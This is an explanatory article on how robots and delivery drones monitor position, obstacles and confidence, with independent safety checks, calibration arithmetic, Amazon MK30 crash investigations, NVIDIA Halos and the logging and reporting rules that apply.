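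Even good calibration isn't enough for dangerous movements. Suppose a movement could injure someone, and the harm is equivalent to a million minutes of work. If an intervention takes 5 minutes, the decision rule requires 99.9995% confidence. Showing that the failure rate is that low would take about 600,000 attempts without a failure. No stockroom could check confidence that precisely, so confidence can't be the basis for allowing the movement.

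Or would put an independent check between the policy and the motors. The policy proposes a movement, and the check permits it, changes it, blocks it, switches to a fallback or calls a person. It tests whether the position and sensor data are reliable, whether the machine can make the movement safely, and whether the rules for that place allow it. The policy's confidence can't override any of these tests.

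One of Or's examples is a warehouse robot driving at 1.2 m/s. The check calculates the distance it needs to stop:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\tau$ the reaction delay of 0.25 s, $a$ the braking rate of 1.6 m/s² and $m$ a safety margin of 0.2 m. The stopping distance is 0.95 m. If an obstructed view means the robot can confirm only 0.8 m of free space, the check rejects the movement, however confident the policy is. The robot can slow to 1.0 m/s instead of stopping, because its stopping distance at that speed is 0.76 m.

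The 0.8 m has to come from a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner that measures the aisle directly, because the policy's own map may be out of date.

The review describes this arrangement but does not test it. Its author is the chief executive of a company, STATE16, and published it under that affiliation. The strongest result it cites for a separate check comes from RoboGuard, which reduced the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. RoboGuard protects robots controlled by language models against harmful plans, so the result is little evidence that a separate check would catch wrong positions or missed grasps. The review also notes that a check can fail if its rules are incomplete or if it responds too late.

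An engineer can test such a check the same way they would test a monitor, by counting the unsafe movements it stopped in time and the safe ones it interrupted. A check that blocks one safe movement in ten would probably tempt workers to switch it off.

When errors are harmless, such as picking up the wrong cardboard box, checking every movement independently would be excessive. Checking the result at the end of each task is enough, and it quickly exposes a large calibration error. A robot that reports 97% confidence but succeeds 80% of the time will fail about 4 of its first 20 tasks. If 97% were correct, the chance of 4 or more failures would be about 0.3%.

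## What do deployed robots and drones monitor, and what have accidents shown?

Operators say they monitor where their machines are, what is around them and whether the hardware works. None of the operators described below appears to publish figures that compare a machine's stated confidence or position error with what happened. Accident investigations provide more detail. Amazon lost two delivery drones in December 2024 when their software registered a landing while they were still in the air, and two more in October 2025 when they flew into the same crane. Both times, the second drone crashed less than ten minutes after the first.

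### What operators say they watch

Most robots in commercial service move around but don't handle unfamiliar objects. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities in 2026, finds that robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods in warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, but are not in commercial use for most industrial and household tasks. Monitoring therefore probably covers mostly position and obstacles, and few working machines yet depend on the confidence of a learned grasping policy.

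Burro, a Philadelphia company, builds wheeled robots that carry and tow loads on farms. Burro says it combines laser scanners, cameras and safety bumpers so that the robots do not depend on one kind of sensor. In The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026), co-founder Vibhor Sood says that satellite positioning is unreliable under tree canopy, the same row of crops looks different at dawn and at midday, and temperatures range from below freezing to 120 °F (49 °C). Sood considers outdoor localisation without fixed markers the main technical bottleneck, particularly as sensors degrade over time. Sood's *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (2026) lists sensor interference and changing greenhouses among the conditions that simulations did not predict.

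These accounts come from Burro, which has a commercial interest in Sood's argument that eight years in the field taught it what no simulation could. The Robot Report article gives no failure counts or measured position errors. Sood's point about degrading sensors still matters for calibration, because dust and sun can gradually make a fitted confidence curve wrong even if the robot's work stays the same.

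CoordinaTEF's *Mowing Robots That Find Their Way Under Solar Panels* describes industrial mowers from SMAUT Technology that cut grass in solar parks without an operator on site. The company's chief executive says the mowers maintain more than 80,000 hectares a year. Satellite positioning fails in some of these places, so SMAUT is testing new localisation software with a European test centre.

Remote pilots drove Coco Robotics' small delivery robots from 2020 until early 2026, according to Machi in *Lessons Learned From Robotic Pizza Delivery In GPS-Stressed LA*. The company's new model drives itself. Coco, which operates in several cities, tracks congestion in real time with on-board sensors and human workers, according to Jones (2026) in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*. Before a launch in a new city, its robots also spend about a week mapping pavements, ramps and obstacles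 such as construction zones.

A remote pilot watches the street continuously and can notice that the map is out of date. Once the robot drives itself, a person may look only when prompted, so the alarms have to be better. The new robot also leaves less time to react because it can travel at up to 13 mph (5.8 m/s) on streets. With the braking rate, delay and margin from the warehouse example, it would need about 12 m to stop, compared with 0.95 m for the warehouse robot.

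An operator with a large fleet would have enough sub-task attempts to check calibration. Burro says its robots drive the equivalent of 3 to 5 years every month. Three years is about 26,000 hours, or 260,000 attempts a month assuming ten sub-tasks an hour. Testing a reported 95% confidence to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 attempts. The obstacle is more likely to be that someone has to record the outcome of each sub-task, or that companies are reluctant to publish their failure rates.

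### A landing at 217 feet

Amazon's MK30 is a six-propeller drone that takes off vertically and then cruises like a plane. ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a consultancy's noise study on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website, outlines its task chain. The drone flies to the customer, drops the package, climbs vertically and follows a set route back to base. It lands away from base only in an emergency, and Amazon calls this a safe contingent landing.

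On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025) reports that one MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, climbed to 217 feet (66 m) and cut the power to its propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet, above a taxiway. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes both crashes to lidar readings that caused the software to register the drones as landed. The lidar uses a laser to measure the distance to the ground.

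The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the probable cause of an Amazon MK30 drone crash in Oregon was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, followed by a loss of power (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). Press accounts differ on whether the weather contributed. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* repeats Bloomberg's report that the update had made the sensors more sensitive and that rain made the false readings worse. But Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day, so the software update is the better-supported cause.

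The first drone failed during or just after its climb from a delivery, but the climb did not cause the failure. The software cut the power because a false altitude led it to register that the drone was on the ground, where cutting the power is correct. A confidence score for that decision would probably have been high, because it would have used the same false altitude.

Other evidence contradicted the false reading. In an ordinary delivery, the drone does not land between dropping the package and reaching its base. If the false reading appeared within one second, it implied a descent of 217 feet per second, more than twice the drone's cruising speed. A barometer or satellite receiver would also have shown the first drone at a height of about 66 m. With the figures used earlier for an ordinary satellite reading, PX4's innovation test allows a gap of 2.9 m, and the 66 m gap was nearly 23 times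 as large.

Such a comparison helps only if the software makes it before cutting the power. Ignoring air resistance, an unpowered drone falls 66 m in about 3.7 seconds, so a remote operator would have had no time to act on an alarm.

The older MK27 had backup landing sensors called squat switches, metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, but Amazon left them off the MK30. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, another copy of the Bloomberg text, cites unnamed people who think the switches might have prevented the crashes. This is plausible, because a software update that changes how the lidar works wouldn't affect a mechanical switch. However, a switch can jam and leave the propellers turning after a real landing, which is a hazard for staff at the base, though a smaller one than a drone falling from 200 feet.

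The FAA approved Amazon's changes to the altitude sensing on 12 March 2025. A company spokesperson said Amazon had used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but declined to describe how the system works, which makes the fix hard for outsiders to judge. If the inputs were two lidars running the same faulty software, for example, both could have registered a landing.

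Amazon had also written that dust near Phoenix could distort altitude data in "extremely rare cases", but gave no rate. Flying reports that the company aims to make 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At that scale, even a fault in one flight in ten million would occur 50 times a year.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an independent copy of the NTSB's factual record, has enough detail to reconstruct the morning's events but gives no probable cause.

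| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The crane arrives at the building site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| About 09:46 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:49 | The crane operator feels an impact and stops work |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone drops from a height of about 200 feet |
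| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, about 160 feet east of the crane |

The sub-task that failed was the flight to the customer. The second drone's recorded track shows no fault before the drop, and a quarter of an hour before it left, the drone had carried out manoeuvres that looked like flight checks. A monitor of position uncertainty would probably not have raised an alarm, because the drone seems to have been where it was supposed to be. The mistake was assuming that the route was clear, which was true at 06:58 but no longer true an hour later.

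Amazon's crews normally scan for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and about midday. The scans are about five hours apart, so an obstacle that goes up at a random time between them stays unnoticed for an average of two and a half hours. The first drone hit the crane nearly two hours after workers finished erecting it.

The planned route also left almost no vertical margin, at about 200 feet against the crane operator's estimate of 197.3 feet for the crane's height. That gap of less than 1 m is smaller than the typical satellite height error of 1.5 m, so a drone could have hit the crane even while reporting that it was exactly on its planned route. The operator estimated that the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet, 35 to 50 feet lower than the recorded track suggests, and the record contains no explanation for the difference.

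A second source of information on board might have shown that the route was not clear. The FAA-hosted noise study describes the MK30 as having "detect and avoid" technology, but neither drone avoided the crane. At its cruising speed of 67 mph (30 m/s), an MK30 would need about 195 m to stop, assuming the drone braking rate and half-second delay used earlier, although it could turn or climb in less. A lattice boom is mostly empty space and may be hard to detect at that distance.

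The second drone was still at the delivery centre for about seven minutes after the first one hit the crane. If Amazon's software had paused the route as soon as a drone on it stopped reporting, the second drone would have stayed on the ground. Lost contact does not always mean a crash, so this rule would cause some false alarms, but they would be cheap. If a pause costs $200 in late deliveries and a lost drone costs $20,000, pausing saves money on average whenever the chance of a second crash is above 1%.

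That chance is much higher than the usual crash rate, because drones in a fleet share software, maps and routes. In Oregon they presumably shared the faulty update, and in Arizona the same out-of-date information. After the Arizona crashes, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association similarly told the FAA that two collisions with one obstacle within minutes suggested a systemic problem. A drone's confidence figure can't take into account what happened to the drone ahead of it unless the fleet software passes that on.

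### Testing the emergency landing

A drone that detects trouble still needs a fallback that works. On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested the MK30's safe contingent landing in Pendleton, during the climb after a delivery. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), staff deliberately put a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle, and an employee then flew another drone above the hovering MK30. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30.

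The crash is a good argument for such tests, because a landing routine that works over an empty yard may fail when a car is parked there. The log should also record the climb and the fallback as separate entries, so that a failed emergency landing doesn't count as a failed climb.

The fallback seems to have worked in a later case, when an MK30 clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, and then made a safe contingent landing. Amazon reported the incident to the authorities itself. The landing is evidence that the drone could recover from a collision, but not that it could predict one.

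All of these cases come from one operator, and they are a biased sample because no investigator writes a report when an altitude check catches a false reading and the drone flies home. The crashes show how monitoring can fail, but not how often it fails or how many accidents it prevents. An operator could provide this information by publishing the number of alarms, diversions and emergency landings per 10,000 flights.

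### Hardware monitoring and NVIDIA Halos

Suppliers now sell monitoring as part of a robot's computer. NVIDIA, the chip maker, offers Halos for Robotics, safety hardware and software that it first developed for self-driving cars. NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computer has more than 22,000 built-in safety mechanisms and a separate safety processor with its own power and clock. The main chip sends hardware error reports to that processor, which can keep working if the main chip fails. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is adding the system to its software for detecting people. These are NVIDIA's claims, and its announcement gives no results from robots in service.

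This kind of monitoring is narrower than monitoring sub-task confidence. It can detect corrupted memory, an unstable voltage or a program that has stopped responding. In the Oregon crashes, a healthy processor given the same wrong altitude would have registered the same false landing, and every hardware check would have passed.

Halos also has an "outside-in" design that is closer to the problem. It uses fixed cameras around a workplace to watch the robots and the people near them, and it can change what a robot does. A camera on the stockroom wall does not rely on the robot's map or wheel measurements, so it could reveal that the robot has docked in the wrong aisle. If the camera locates robots only to within 20 cm, though, it could catch the wrong aisle but not a dock 8 cm off its mark.

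### Logs and reports that the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. Companies that hold the logs must keep them for at least six months. Article 12 does not mention confidence or position uncertainty, so a maker could probably comply by logging faults and mode changes.

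The duty does not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act leaves drones and cars to aviation and vehicle rules, which must take its requirements into account. A stockroom robot may not count as high-risk if its learned policy only picks boxes and a separate certified scanner protects people.

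US rules concentrate on crashes. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* states that Congress requires the agency to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. The agency has more choice about lesser events. It examined the Arizona collisions, which its record classes as an incident, but left the cable strike in Waco to the FAA. Operators flying small drones under Part 107, the FAA's general rules, must report within ten days any flight that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. A separate 2021 order from NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of self-driving cars.

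These rules establish that a crash happened, but investigators can reconstruct the machine's decisions only from what it recorded. The Arizona record includes the second drone's height and position almost to the second, because investigators had its flight data. It does not show whether the obstacle sensors registered the crane. If they did, the fault lay in the software's response, and if they didn't, Amazon needs better sensors or more frequent scans.
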